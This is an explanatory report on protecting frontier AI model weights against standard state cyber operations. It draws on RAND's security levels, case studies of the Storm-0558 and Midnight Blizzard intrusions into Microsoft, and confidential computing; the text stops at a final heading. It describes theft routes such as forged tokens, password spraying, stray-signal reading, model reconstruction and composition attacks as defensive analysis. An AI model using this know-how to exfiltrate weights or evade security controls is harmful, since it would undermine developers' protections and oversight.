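# Protecting AI model weights against routine state cyber operations

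## The attacker, the security levels and what level 4 adds

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The training software feeds the model text or images and adjusts billions of these numbers to reduce the errors in its predictions. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, have to protect that file from people, some of them working for states, who want the model's abilities without the developer's restrictions.

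*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US nonprofit research organisation RAND, uses five security levels to describe how much protection is needed against each kind of attacker. A system at level 4 (SL4) should stop most routine operations by the world's leading state hackers, but not the few operations on which those states spend the most.

### What a thief gains

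Training is the expensive part of developing a model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a developer also needs data and years of research. A thief who has the weights skips all of this and needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. RAND priced the computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The developer can't monitor the stolen copy, because its monitoring runs on its own servers.

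Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the 2024 report, that a stolen training method is worth little to a buyer without chips, data and engineers, whereas a stolen weight file works at once.

A developer cannot recall stolen weights. It may not even notice the theft, because the original stays in place, and each further copy costs almost nothing to make. Nearly all of the protection therefore has to work before the weights leave the developer's systems. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

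The size of the weights helps the defender. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture but not its weights, which already ran to terabytes for frontier models in 2024. Moving one terabyte over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours, long enough for someone to notice. Over the 100-gigabit links that data centres use, it takes little more than a minute, so size is only an advantage if the developer limits outbound bandwidth. The advantage would also shrink if much smaller models became dangerous enough to be worth protecting.

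Customers expect to use the model over the internet at any hour, so a developer cannot simply keep the weights offline. RAND considers five settings in which the weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, public access through an online interface, and installation on a customer's own machines. Its benchmark covers only theft and copying, not sabotage of the model or misuse by paying customers.

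### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers by the resources behind a single operation. The lowest category, OC1, is roughly one amateur with several days and $1,000. OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. It also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have less money and skill but already have access. OC4 and OC5 are state operations. Each category includes the abilities of those below it. A system at a given security level can probably stop attackers in the category with the same number.

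The relevant attacker for level 4 is the standard state operation, OC4. Nevo and colleagues define it as an operation no more capable than about 100 people working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million. These people have experience in fields such as cybersecurity, recruiting human sources and physical break-ins. They can use vast existing infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications networks. Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies work at this scale, and the top cyber states can run such operations more than 100 times a year. For comparison, RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

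The $10 million covers a single operation and excludes the tools the attacker already has. Security teams often judge a defence by what it would cost to break, such as $500,000 for a way to take over the Chrome browser. But a state may already have paid that to attack another target, and can reuse the tool at little extra cost.

A top-priority operation, OC5, has about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion, which is ten times the staff and a hundred times the money of a standard operation. It also has skills years ahead of public knowledge and access that the state has built up over decades. Even the most capable states run only a handful of these. RAND words its claim for level 5 more cautiously than its claim for level 4: a level 4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations", while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones. In 2024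 RAND thought level 5 was out of reach, and expected that any developer who tried for it would need help from the national security community.

"Likely" and "most" also allow for some failures at level 4. RAND attaches no percentage to either word, but if a system had an 80 percent chance of defeating each attempt, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts would succeed would still be about two in three. States that can mount more than 100 operations a year can try repeatedly.

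### How RAND built the benchmark

RAND uses "benchmark" to mean a list of measures that experts consider the minimum for a given level. The list is based mainly on interviews with 32 people (the methodology chapter's count; the conclusion gives 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in security. The others were government security specialists, experts from the security industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

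Nevo and colleagues compiled 38 attack vectors from these interviews and the published record. An attack vector is a distinct technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights, and the 38 range from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. The researchers included a technique if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public.

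The experts then scored how feasible each technique is for each category of attacker. Scores run from 1, a chance of success of up to 20 percent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 percent, in steps of 20 percentage points. The hypothetical victim is an average technology company with level 1 security. If a technique is designed to beat a particular defence, the victim also has that defence. Success means making useful progress towards the weights, which can fall far short of stealing them. A measure against a technique belongs to the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 for that technique.

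By RAND's count, eight techniques are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states. The scores show eight that open up at OC4:

- deliberate backdoors in security products or encryption
- reconstructing a model from its answers
- reading secrets from a machine's stray signals, such as radio emissions
- evading physical access controls
- breaking tamper-resistant hardware
- armed break-in
- placing an agent among job candidates
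- pressure on the organisation through someone with leverage over it

A ninth, military takeover, becomes feasible only at OC5. Most of the eight have little to do with ordinary hacking, which is why the level 4 measures extend to guards, staff vetting and the choice of investors. "Infeasible" is a loose term here, since a score of 1 allows up to a one-in-five chance of success.

Criminals can already attempt to get access to zero-days at scale, wiretap, and find an extra, less secure copy of the data, but all three are much easier for a state. Each technique's score rises by two points between OC3 and OC4, with finding an extra copy going from 3 to 5. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor and the security community do not yet know about or have not yet fixed, and a state can hold many at once.

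All of this is structured opinion, as RAND did not build a level 4 system and attack it. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the techniques, and the published scores are roughly the middle of the views RAND heard. The scores describe attacks on a weakly defended company, so they indicate which threats a developer must plan for but are little evidence of how well the level 4 measures would hold. RAND offers the benchmark as a guide for security teams, not as a certification standard.

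### What level 4 adds to level 3

An intruder goes through several stages to steal a file, and different controls act at different stages. The intruder may enter through a zero-day or with an employee's login. Many companies route logins through an identity provider, the service that checks who a user is and issues the tokens that other systems accept as proof. Anyone who controls the identity provider can pose as any employee. The intruder then moves from the first machine to a second, and the time this takes is called the breakout time. The time between entry and discovery is called the dwell time. An intruder who reaches the weights before anyone notices must still move a very large file out of the network.

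Several of the best-known measures against this already belong to level 3. At that level, a developer keeps the weights in a small number of managed locations, limits how many people can access them, and requires multi-party approval, meaning that two or more people must agree to a sensitive action before it takes effect. Doing all this well meets only part of level 3. Level 4 keeps these measures and adds physical separation, hardware enforcement and more redundancy. The table follows RAND's detailed lists, with levels 1 and 2 representing ordinary commercial practice.

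| | Ordinary commercial practice (levels 1 and 2) | Level 3 | What level 4 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | Servers, not laptops; researchers may make further copies | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | Only protected enclosures, physically separate from the outside |
| People with access | The whole development team concerned | At most 100 with output-limited access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, 20 able to make copies | Continuing reliability checks on those with direct access |
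| Approval | Login with a hardware security key; a record of each sensitive action | Two people for changes to sensitive code; several, including a key executive, for a full copy | A delay, for example 24 hours, before new interface code takes effect |
| Data going out | Encryption in transit | A cap on some routes | A hardware cap on all connections together |
| Weights in use | No specific protection | Interfaces that make copying difficult | Decryption only inside a trusted execution environment |
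| Physical access | Guarded data centre, visitor log | Two locked entries or staffed checkpoints on every route | Guards and electronic systems that stop even a pair of people; no phones or laptops nearby |
| Monitoring | Logs of sensitive actions | Automatic anomaly detection and human review of samples | Logs that the hardware makes uneditable; an alert for any unfamiliar behaviour |
| Redundancy | None specified | Two independent security layers | Four independent security layers |

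The level 4 design centres on a protected enclosure, a physically separate machine, room or data centre that holds weights and has only defined connections to the outside. The feasibility scores give this choice some support. For digital access to an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any other, Nevo and colleagues give OC4 a score of 2 and OC5 a score of 4. This means complete isolation would probably hold against a standard state operation and probably fail against a top-priority one. A level 4 enclosure is weaker than a true air gap because customers' questions must get in and answers must get out, so the remaining connections need their own controls.

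Hardware enforcement guards against an attacker with a supply of zero-days, because any rule that exists only in software may then fail without warning. RAND holds that at level 4 a developer should no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. An output cap, which limits how much data may leave the enclosure in a given time, can instead rely on a cable that physically cannot carry more. A trusted execution environment (TEE) applies the same idea inside the processor. It is a hardware-isolated part that keeps data encrypted and unreadable to the rest of the machine while in use. Such hardware can also produce attestation, which is signed evidence of the code and configuration a machine is running. Attestation is most useful alongside binary authorization, a machine-enforced rule that only programs built from reviewed and approved source code may run.

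RAND also doubles the number of independent security layers from two to four, because it expects a state to break some of them. A layer is independent if its designers believe it would hold even if every other layer had failed completely.

### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's interviewees largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. They differed over the details of level 3, which some wanted a little stricter and others a little looser. They disagreed more fundamentally about levels 4 and 5, with views ranging from experts who thought the level 3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, including states, to experts who thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation. The most contested measures were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture, and output caps were debated especially heatedly. Experts also agreed more readily on which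 measures to include than on which contribute most to security.

Experts overwhelmingly agreed on two points. Many said independently that everything else depends on modern, well-run basic infrastructure, because a security team cannot monitor or control systems it does not properly manage. They also backed confidential computing, which is built on TEEs, as the next major step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

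The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted in 2025 split in a similar way. They were asked about protecting training methods, which are harder to contain than weights. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as shielding rooms against stray signals, were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly called them essential. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and that the most expensive measures were a heavy expense, but they disagreed about whether protecting the training methods justified the disruption.

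RAND's own scores suggest that level 3 is not enough, unless states seldom use the eight extra techniques against companies or level 3 measures happen to block them. Public evidence cannot settle whether either is true. Many of the national security experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of known cases will be too low. However, outsiders cannot check that testimony, and it concerns attacks at the top of the scale more than the standard operations that a level 4 system has to stop.

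## How state hackers twice broke into Microsoft

Two of the publicly known state intrusions were into Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies and a large seller of security products. In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that US investigators link to China, forged login tokens to read the email of senior American officials. Later that year a group called Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, got into the email of Microsoft executives. There is no public sign that either group was looking for model weights. Their budgets and staffing are secret, so we can only guess, though reasonably, that these were standard state operations in RAND's sense. The two cases are useful because the public record covers most of the intruders' route.

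### Storm-0558: a valid signature from the wrong key

When a user logs in, the identity provider issues a token and signs it with a private key. Other services check the signature with the matching public key and let the user in if it is valid. Anyone who obtains the private key can forge tokens for other users without their passwords. Storm-0558 had such a key, which Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com. It should not have worked for company or government email.

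Microsoft ran consumer and business logins as separate systems with separate keys. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes how that separation failed. In September 2018, the company began publishing both systems' public keys in a common list because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. A service using the list had to check that a token's signature matched a listed key and that the key belonged to the right system for the account. Microsoft documented the second check but did not build it into the software library that developers used to validate tokens. In 2022, the mail system's developers switched to the common list and assumed that the library did all the checking. From then on, business mail accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

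Microsoft had also meant to retire the key in March 2021, two years before the intrusion, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US Department of Homeland Security. The Board found that Microsoft's business login system replaced its keys automatically, but staff replaced the consumer keys by hand, and not often. They stopped altogether in 2021, after a major cloud outage that the company linked to the manual process. Microsoft had no alarm to flag old keys. Its systems no longer signed anything with the 2016 key, but they still accepted tokens signed with it.

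Together, the key and the missing check let the group open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, but it opened relatively few. Microsoft thinks the group held back to avoid detection. The Board counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The key would also have worked on other applications that trusted the same login system, although Microsoft found no sign that the group had tried them.

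### The alarm came from a customer

Microsoft dates the first access to 15 May 2023, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, since Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. Microsoft did not notice the intrusion, but the State Department detected unusual access to its own mail on 15 June. The next day, a rule that the department's security team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", set off several alerts.

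The rule checked a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailbox contents. State's analysts had worked out how each application normally interacted with the mail system, and the rule flagged departures from that pattern. Microsoft supplied this log only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. Even organisations that had the log seldom analysed it closely, because it is so large. The flagged activity could have been harmless, and the rule had raised false alarms before. State rated the event as moderate but investigated it and contacted Microsoft on Friday 16 June.

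Microsoft needed another ten days to understand what was happening. Its investigators first assumed that malware on customers' devices was stealing properly issued tokens, according to Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023). Because of this theory, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. On 26 June Microsoft realised that its login system had never issued the tokens. The rest of the search was easier because no Microsoft system signs business tokens with a consumer key, so any token signed that way had to come from the intruders. By the end of June Microsoft had revoked the key, and the group almost immediately began phishing to regain the mailboxes it had lost, some of which it had been able to read for at least six weeks.

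Other victims struggled to find out what they had lost. The Commerce Department had no premium licence, so Microsoft could switch on the detailed log only from that point forward and had no full record of the earlier weeks. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, re-enacted the email theft and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving traces in MailItemsAccessed. The forged logins passed every check Microsoft made on them. The group was detected because people who knew what normal access looked like read a record of access to the data itself, and a developer could monitor access to model weights in the same way.

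### How the key got out

Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key when the Board finished its review in March 2024. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 it published the one it considered most probable. Under this hypothesis, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021, and the resulting crash dump, a snapshot of the failed program's memory, contained the key by mistake. Staff would then have moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's account.

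Soon after publishing this, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023 but did not correct its public explanation until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that the key left the signing system through staff errors and that the group obtained it through the engineer's account.

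The evidence for the engineer's compromise is stronger. In April 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company, and it believes Storm-0558 had already compromised a device belonging to one of the company's engineers. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login. The group captured a token and replayed it to enter Microsoft's network, where it was active between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting this intrusion with the theft of the key, partly because it had not kept the logs that might have shown a connection. The Board also could not establish whether the group had taken other keys.

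A signing key is tiny, so an output cap that could hold back a weight file would not have stopped this theft.

### Midnight Blizzard: from a test account to source code

Midnight Blizzard got in without exploiting any flaw in Microsoft's software. In its first disclosure, Microsoft (2024) dated the entry to late November 2023, and in guidance for other security teams a week later Microsoft (2024) described the steps:

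1. The group tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts. It kept the number of attempts low enough to avoid triggering a block, and sent them through home internet connections so that they seemed to come from ordinary users.
2. One password opened an account in an old test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud that was not in live use. The account did not have multifactor login, which requires something more than a password.
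3. From there the group found and took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. Such an application has permissions of its own and can use them when no employee is logged in.
4. The group created more applications, made a new user account to approve them, and used the old application to give them a role that opens mailboxes.

Midnight Blizzard then read the mail of senior leaders and of staff in the security and legal teams, at first looking for what Microsoft knew about the group. Microsoft's own security team discovered the intrusion on 12 January 2024, at least six weeks after it began, using logs of programs accessing mail and its knowledge of the group's habits. Searching for known hostile internet addresses would have been of little use because the group changed its connections so often.

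Microsoft cut off the group's access to the mail accounts on about 13 January, according to the stock market filings reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). It then had no evidence that the group had reached source code, live systems or AI systems. But the stolen mail contained passwords and other secrets, including some that customers had sent to Microsoft. By 8 March, Microsoft (2024) had found that the group was using these to get into source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the group's activity, such as password guessing, had risen as much as tenfold in February. Fortune (2024) reported the next day that Microsoft was still trying to evict the hackers. The company had found no evidence that they had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

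The test tenant was not in live use, and a security team ranking its systems by value would have put it near the bottom. It mattered because of the permissions held by one application inside it. An AI developer that guards its weight servers well can have the same problem if a forgotten program elsewhere still has permission to access them.

### The Board's verdict

The Board's April 2024 report on Storm-0558 concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". The 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its consumer keys. If the mail system had checked which system a key belonged to, the group could not have used it to access mail at the State Department or any other organisation. The Board also cited the Midnight Blizzard intrusion as a sign that Microsoft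 had still not fixed its weaknesses months later.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's harshest comparison was between Microsoft and other cloud providers. Google records the tokens it issues in a database where possible, so it can spot a forged one. Amazon Web Services has customers sign each request separately, which leaves no reusable token to steal, and Oracle requires every customer to have its own pair of keys. The Board found that Microsoft's competitors had strengthened their login systems in response to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google has since linked the group behind Aurora to Storm-0558, so Microsoft had more than a decade's warning about attackers of this kind.

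The Board learned about these defences from the companies that run them, and its report describes no test of whether they would stop the same group. The Board's word "preventable" also covers only the stolen-key route. Storm-0558 turned to phishing as soon as it lost the key, and might have read some of the mail that way even if it had never had the key, though phishing would hardly have let it open whichever mailbox it chose.

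The report made 25 recommendations. The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reform, with dates, and to consider giving security work priority over new features until security had substantially improved. It advised all cloud providers to replace signing keys automatically and often, for example monthly, to store them in isolated systems, and to tie each token to a single session or request. It also advised them to keep records of all access to a key for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterwards, and to give customers logs of access to their data at no extra charge. Each of the technical measures for protecting logins was already used by at least one large provider. The Board also asked CISA to check every year which measures the providers had adopted, and to publish the results.

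The Board could not follow this up because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025. The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against US telecommunications companies. Official guidance on the underlying problem has been slow. KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026) summarises recommendations from CISA and the US standards agency NIST on protecting tokens and signing keys. The recommendations are voluntary and were still in draft in February 2026.

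### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report. Its main response is the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme it launched in November 2023, the month Midnight Blizzard broke in.

Some of the work directly addresses the route Storm-0558 used. In its April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, Microsoft said it had put its signing keys in hardware security modules, which are built to use a key without releasing it. It had also moved the consumer signing service onto confidential virtual machines, which rely on trusted execution environments. A single standard library was by then checking 90 percent of the business login system's tokens for Microsoft's own applications. By November 2025, Microsoft had moved about 95 percent of the machines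 that sign business tokens to confidential computing. RAND had judged this technology unready in mid-2024, so Microsoft's use of it is some evidence that it has matured.

The latest report, from July 2026, covers the weaknesses that Midnight Blizzard used. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant multifactor login protects 99.97 percent of user and device pairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reports 92% Adoption Rate for Phishing-Resistant MFA Among Corporate Users* reported 92 percent in April 2025, but for employee accounts rather than user and device pairs. Microsoft has also removed 1.4 million unused applications. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025)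 listed 28 objectives, so if the list is unchanged, the other ten are further behind.

These are large improvements, but an average is a poor measure of how exposed the worst-protected account is. Midnight Blizzard needed only one account and one application, and 0.03 percent of a million pairs is still 300. The two intrusions also provide little evidence of how well level 4 measures would work, because both groups got through gaps in more basic ones. The table matches each failure to a control that would have stopped it or, for the missing logs, exposed it sooner. The match is least certain for the key theft, because the route is unknown.

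| Intrusion | Failure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558 | Microsoft let an infected device from an acquired company onto its network | Check an acquired company's devices for intruders before connecting them |
| Storm-0558 | The signing key left the signing system | Keep keys in hardware that never releases them |
| Storm-0558 | The 2016 key still worked in 2023 | Replace keys automatically, with an alarm for old ones |
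| Storm-0558 | Business mail accepted a consumer key | Use one library that checks both the signature and the key's owner |
| Storm-0558 | Microsoft accepted tokens it had never issued | Check each token against a database of issued tokens |
| Storm-0558 | Most victims had no log of who had read their mail | Give every customer access logs, and watch them for unusual patterns |
| Midnight Blizzard | A password alone opened a test account | Require multifactor login on every account, including test accounts |
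| Midnight Blizzard | An old test application could open the way to corporate mail | Remove unused applications and limit the rights of the rest |
| Midnight Blizzard | Stolen mail contained working passwords and keys | Keep secrets out of mail, and replace any that leak |

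## Reducing the copies of the weights and enclosing the rest

Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft through a test account that nobody had retired. An intruder who reached a forgotten copy of the weights would not even need to go further. RAND warns that thieves can take the weights from a less secure extra copy even if the developer's security is otherwise comprehensive. A developer therefore has to find every copy, delete those it does not need and put the rest inside protected enclosures.

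### Finding every copy

Training alone produces many copies. The software regularly saves the weights as a checkpoint, so that a crash does not waste weeks of computing. An early checkpoint may be worth little to a thief, but one from the last days of training is nearly as good as the finished model. The search also has to cover:

- research copies, which staff make to test or modify a model
- serving copies, in each data centre that answers users' questions
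- backups, including automatic backups of a whole storage system that happens to contain weights
- copies on customers' own machines, if the developer offers this
- leftovers, such as temporary files from a move between data centres

Crash dumps belong on the list too, because a dump from a machine that runs a model could contain part of the weights. Microsoft once suspected that its signing key had leaked through a crash dump.

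The inventory should include compressed and partial copies of the weights as well as the original file. Engineers often compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, and RAND notes that versions with only 4 bits per weight still perform decently. Such a copy is a quarter of the size of a 16-bit original, and a search for the original's digital fingerprint will miss it. RAND also thinks that as little as a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities, because many models consist of parts specialised for different work.

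At level 2, researchers may make their own copies of the weights, but the developer must either block copies that break its storage rules or search the network for them regularly. Blocking is stronger, because a search finds only copies it can recognise, and only after they have existed for a while. At level 3, staff can no longer make extra copies themselves.

Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND rules out laptops from level 2 upwards. Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 or getting to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. They may not have progressed much since. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* relayed a Financial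 Times report that security reviews had put both companies at or just below level 3 of five.

### Fixing the number and approving new copies

RAND sets no maximum number of copies, and the few managed locations it allows may include separate ones for training, research and production. A single location can still have the weights loaded on many machines, because a popular model needs many to serve all its users. The developer should therefore count both locations and machines.

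A developer can delete an encrypted copy by destroying its key. This is quicker than overwriting terabytes on many disks, but it only works if nobody has kept another copy of the key. If the developer deletes checkpoints, researchers can no longer study how the model changed during training or restart from an earlier point. The developer may keep a few for this reason, but each one needs the same protection as the finished model.

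Sometimes a developer needs a new copy of the weights, for example to open another data centre. Under RAND's level 3 rules, which also apply at level 4, several people must approve the copying, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Each approval covers one occasion and a fixed number of copies, and the new copies must stay within the existing access controls. Only a few employees can do the copying, and the developer monitors and records it.

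The record gives the security team an approved number of copies to compare with the results of later searches. If a search finds five copies and the record lists four, the team knows it has a problem.

### Inside the protected enclosure

The simplest protected enclosure is a single dedicated server. Any other program on that server, or any other customer sharing it, would give an intruder another way in. The same rule applies to machines that hold the encryption keys. Each defined connection to the outside passes through simple, specialised hardware and counts towards the output cap.

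The developer then removes every other means of communication it can. RAND lists cameras, speakers, sound hardware, Wi-Fi modules and antennas. Staff take out the USB ports or fill them with epoxy, and switch off any feature that automatically runs software from a newly attached device. These steps matter even in an empty room, because they leave an intruder fewer places to plug in a device.

States have used this kind of access before. Stuxnet, for example, was malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. According to a press report cited by RAND, the attackers set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant with the malware on a USB device, and they attacked five of the plant's suppliers first. Glued USB ports would have blocked that delivery, though a mechanic with time alone at a machine might have found another method. An operation of that size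 was probably closer to RAND's top-priority category than to its standard one, but a standard operation can also include breaking into buildings and recruiting insiders.

Level 4 therefore also bans phones, laptops, USB sticks and other digital devices inside the enclosure and near it. The ban is looser around the company's wider network, where employees may get exceptions but visitors may never bring a phone. Outsiders may never access the weights or the enclosure. A developer that wants to install a model on a customer's premises would seem to need an enclosure there that the customer's own staff cannot enter.

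### Walls and stray signals

Electronic equipment gives off weak radio and electrical signals that vary with the data it is processing. TEMPEST is the US government's name for both spying on these signals and protecting against such spying. At level 4, RAND requires protection only against the simplest TEMPEST attacks. Machines that hold weights may not be in a room with untrusted devices, visible through a window, or near a thin wall with an untrusted space on the other side. The signals fade with distance, so separation alone makes spying harder.

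RAND rates reading stray signals as feasible for a standard state operation, but it includes the full shielding that governments use for secret material only at level 5, which leaves some risk at lower levels. This compromise is reasonable for the weights, because collecting terabytes from faint signals would take a very long time. It is weaker for encryption keys, which are only a few hundred bits long, although a thief who recovered a key this way would still need to get the encrypted file.

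A developer can't rely on ordinary data centre certification to cover such emissions. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, an analysis of gaps in current standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that those standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions outside classified sites.

### Guards and doors

Level 3 requires two locked entries or staffed checkpoints on every route, frequent sweeps of the premises for intruders (for example, every hour), and sweeps for hidden devices about once a month. At level 4, both people and electronic systems guard every route at all times, and no individual or pair can reach the enclosure without further approval or validation. A state that has recruited two employees would therefore also need a third person or a way to defeat the electronic system.

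RAND also recommends recording every entry both digitally and in a paper logbook. An intruder who alters the digital record would still have to alter the paper one to hide the entry.

RAND rates an armed break-in as feasible for a standard state operation but does not require armed guards until level 5. The guards at level 4 would mainly delay such a raid and raise the alarm. One reason to encrypt the weights even while they are in use is that raiders could then carry off only encrypted data.

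### One server or a whole data centre

RAND allows enclosures of very different sizes. If the enclosure is a single device, the rules apply to every connection that device has. If it is a whole data centre, they apply to traffic between the data centre and anywhere outside it, including the developer's own offices.

A small enclosure has fewer people, programs and cables inside it, so the security team can check each of them. But a model with terabytes of weights does not fit on one AI chip, and training such a model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. If each server were its own enclosure, the traffic between servers would count against the output caps, so the boundary for training will usually have to go around a large group of machines.

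Enclosing a whole data centre enlarges the trusted area. An intruder on one machine inside can move to the others without crossing the boundary again. The developer also has to trust every technician, cooling controller and network switch inside. A developer can combine a large enclosure for training with smaller ones for research or for serving the model. However, each enclosure contains a copy of the weights, so adding enclosures conflicts with reducing the number of copies.

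RAND suspected in 2024 that standard cloud service could not meet these rules, but thought a more specialised service might. It did not explain why in detail, though some reasons follow from the rules. Cloud providers normally put many customers' machines in the same hall, but RAND considers any cloud arrangement insufficient unless the developer's hardware has at least its own room. The provider's staff also maintain the machines, often over a management network that the customer does not control, and a cap on "all connections" would have to include that network.

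At level 3, RAND accepted a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud. A developer that leases a whole building avoids sharing a server room, but it still has to decide who employs the technicians and who controls the management network. These decisions are much easier to settle in the lease than after the machines are running.

### Encrypting the weights while they are in use

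Ordinary encryption protects a file stored on a disk or crossing a network. But to run the model, the machine has to decrypt the weights into memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can read them. A state with a stock of zero-days may be able to gain that control. Confidential computing addresses this weakness by decrypting the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

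RAND sets four conditions, because a TEE can serve many purposes and some uses would not protect weights at all:

- The TEE itself generates the key that encrypts the weights, and the key never leaves it.
- The TEE runs only code that the developer has specified in advance, audited and signed.
- The code releases only the model's response, and never the weights, the key or anything else.
- The TEE withstands physical attack.

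A system that met these conditions could work as follows:

1. The chip starts up, checks that the manufacturer has signed its internal software, and refuses to run anything else.
2. The TEE creates its key. It also produces attestation, signed with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip, so that the developer can check which chip and code it is dealing with.
3. A machine in another enclosure encrypts a copy of the weights so that only this TEE can decrypt it.
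4. The encrypted weights pass through the ordinary part of the server. The chip blocks the server's access to the relevant memory and only then decrypts them.
5. The signed code runs the model on a user's question, and the chip encrypts the answer before the server can touch it.

Someone who copied the file between the third and fourth steps could not use it on any other chip. This leaves fewer copies worth stealing, but the machine that prepares the encrypted copy handles readable weights and so needs full protection. If the chip fails, its copy is lost too, and the developer has to prepare another from a surviving original.

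The rule about signed code matters as much as the encryption, because even a perfectly sealed TEE would be useless if an intruder could load a program that printed out the weights. Approved code can also leak data if the server can choose the order in which its parts run. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls this a composition attack, in which the attacker combines operations that are harmless alone into a sequence that leaks data. To prevent this, the chip can check the order of the operations. Alternatively, developers can combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these do not leak data either alone or together.

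### What products could do in 2026

RAND included confidential computing at security level 4 only "when available", and the 2024 versions for AI chips had no protection against physical attack. Microsoft later used it for signing logins, but that involves small keys rather than terabytes of weights spread over many AI chips.

AI chips still had important gaps in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues give the example of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which depend on a TEE in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. An attacker who breaks that TEE therefore also weakens the AI chip's protection. Commercial makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist, so RAND's fourth condition was still unmet. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip protects its memory without trusting the main processor.

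Software to manage the process is also at an early stage. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, which ties weights to approved hardware. But *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in September that the public demonstration used made-up evidence, not evidence from real chips. The demonstration can show how the approval rules would work, but not whether the hardware would enforce them.

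Experts still regard this work as unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do next. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth.

### What physical attacks mean for the design

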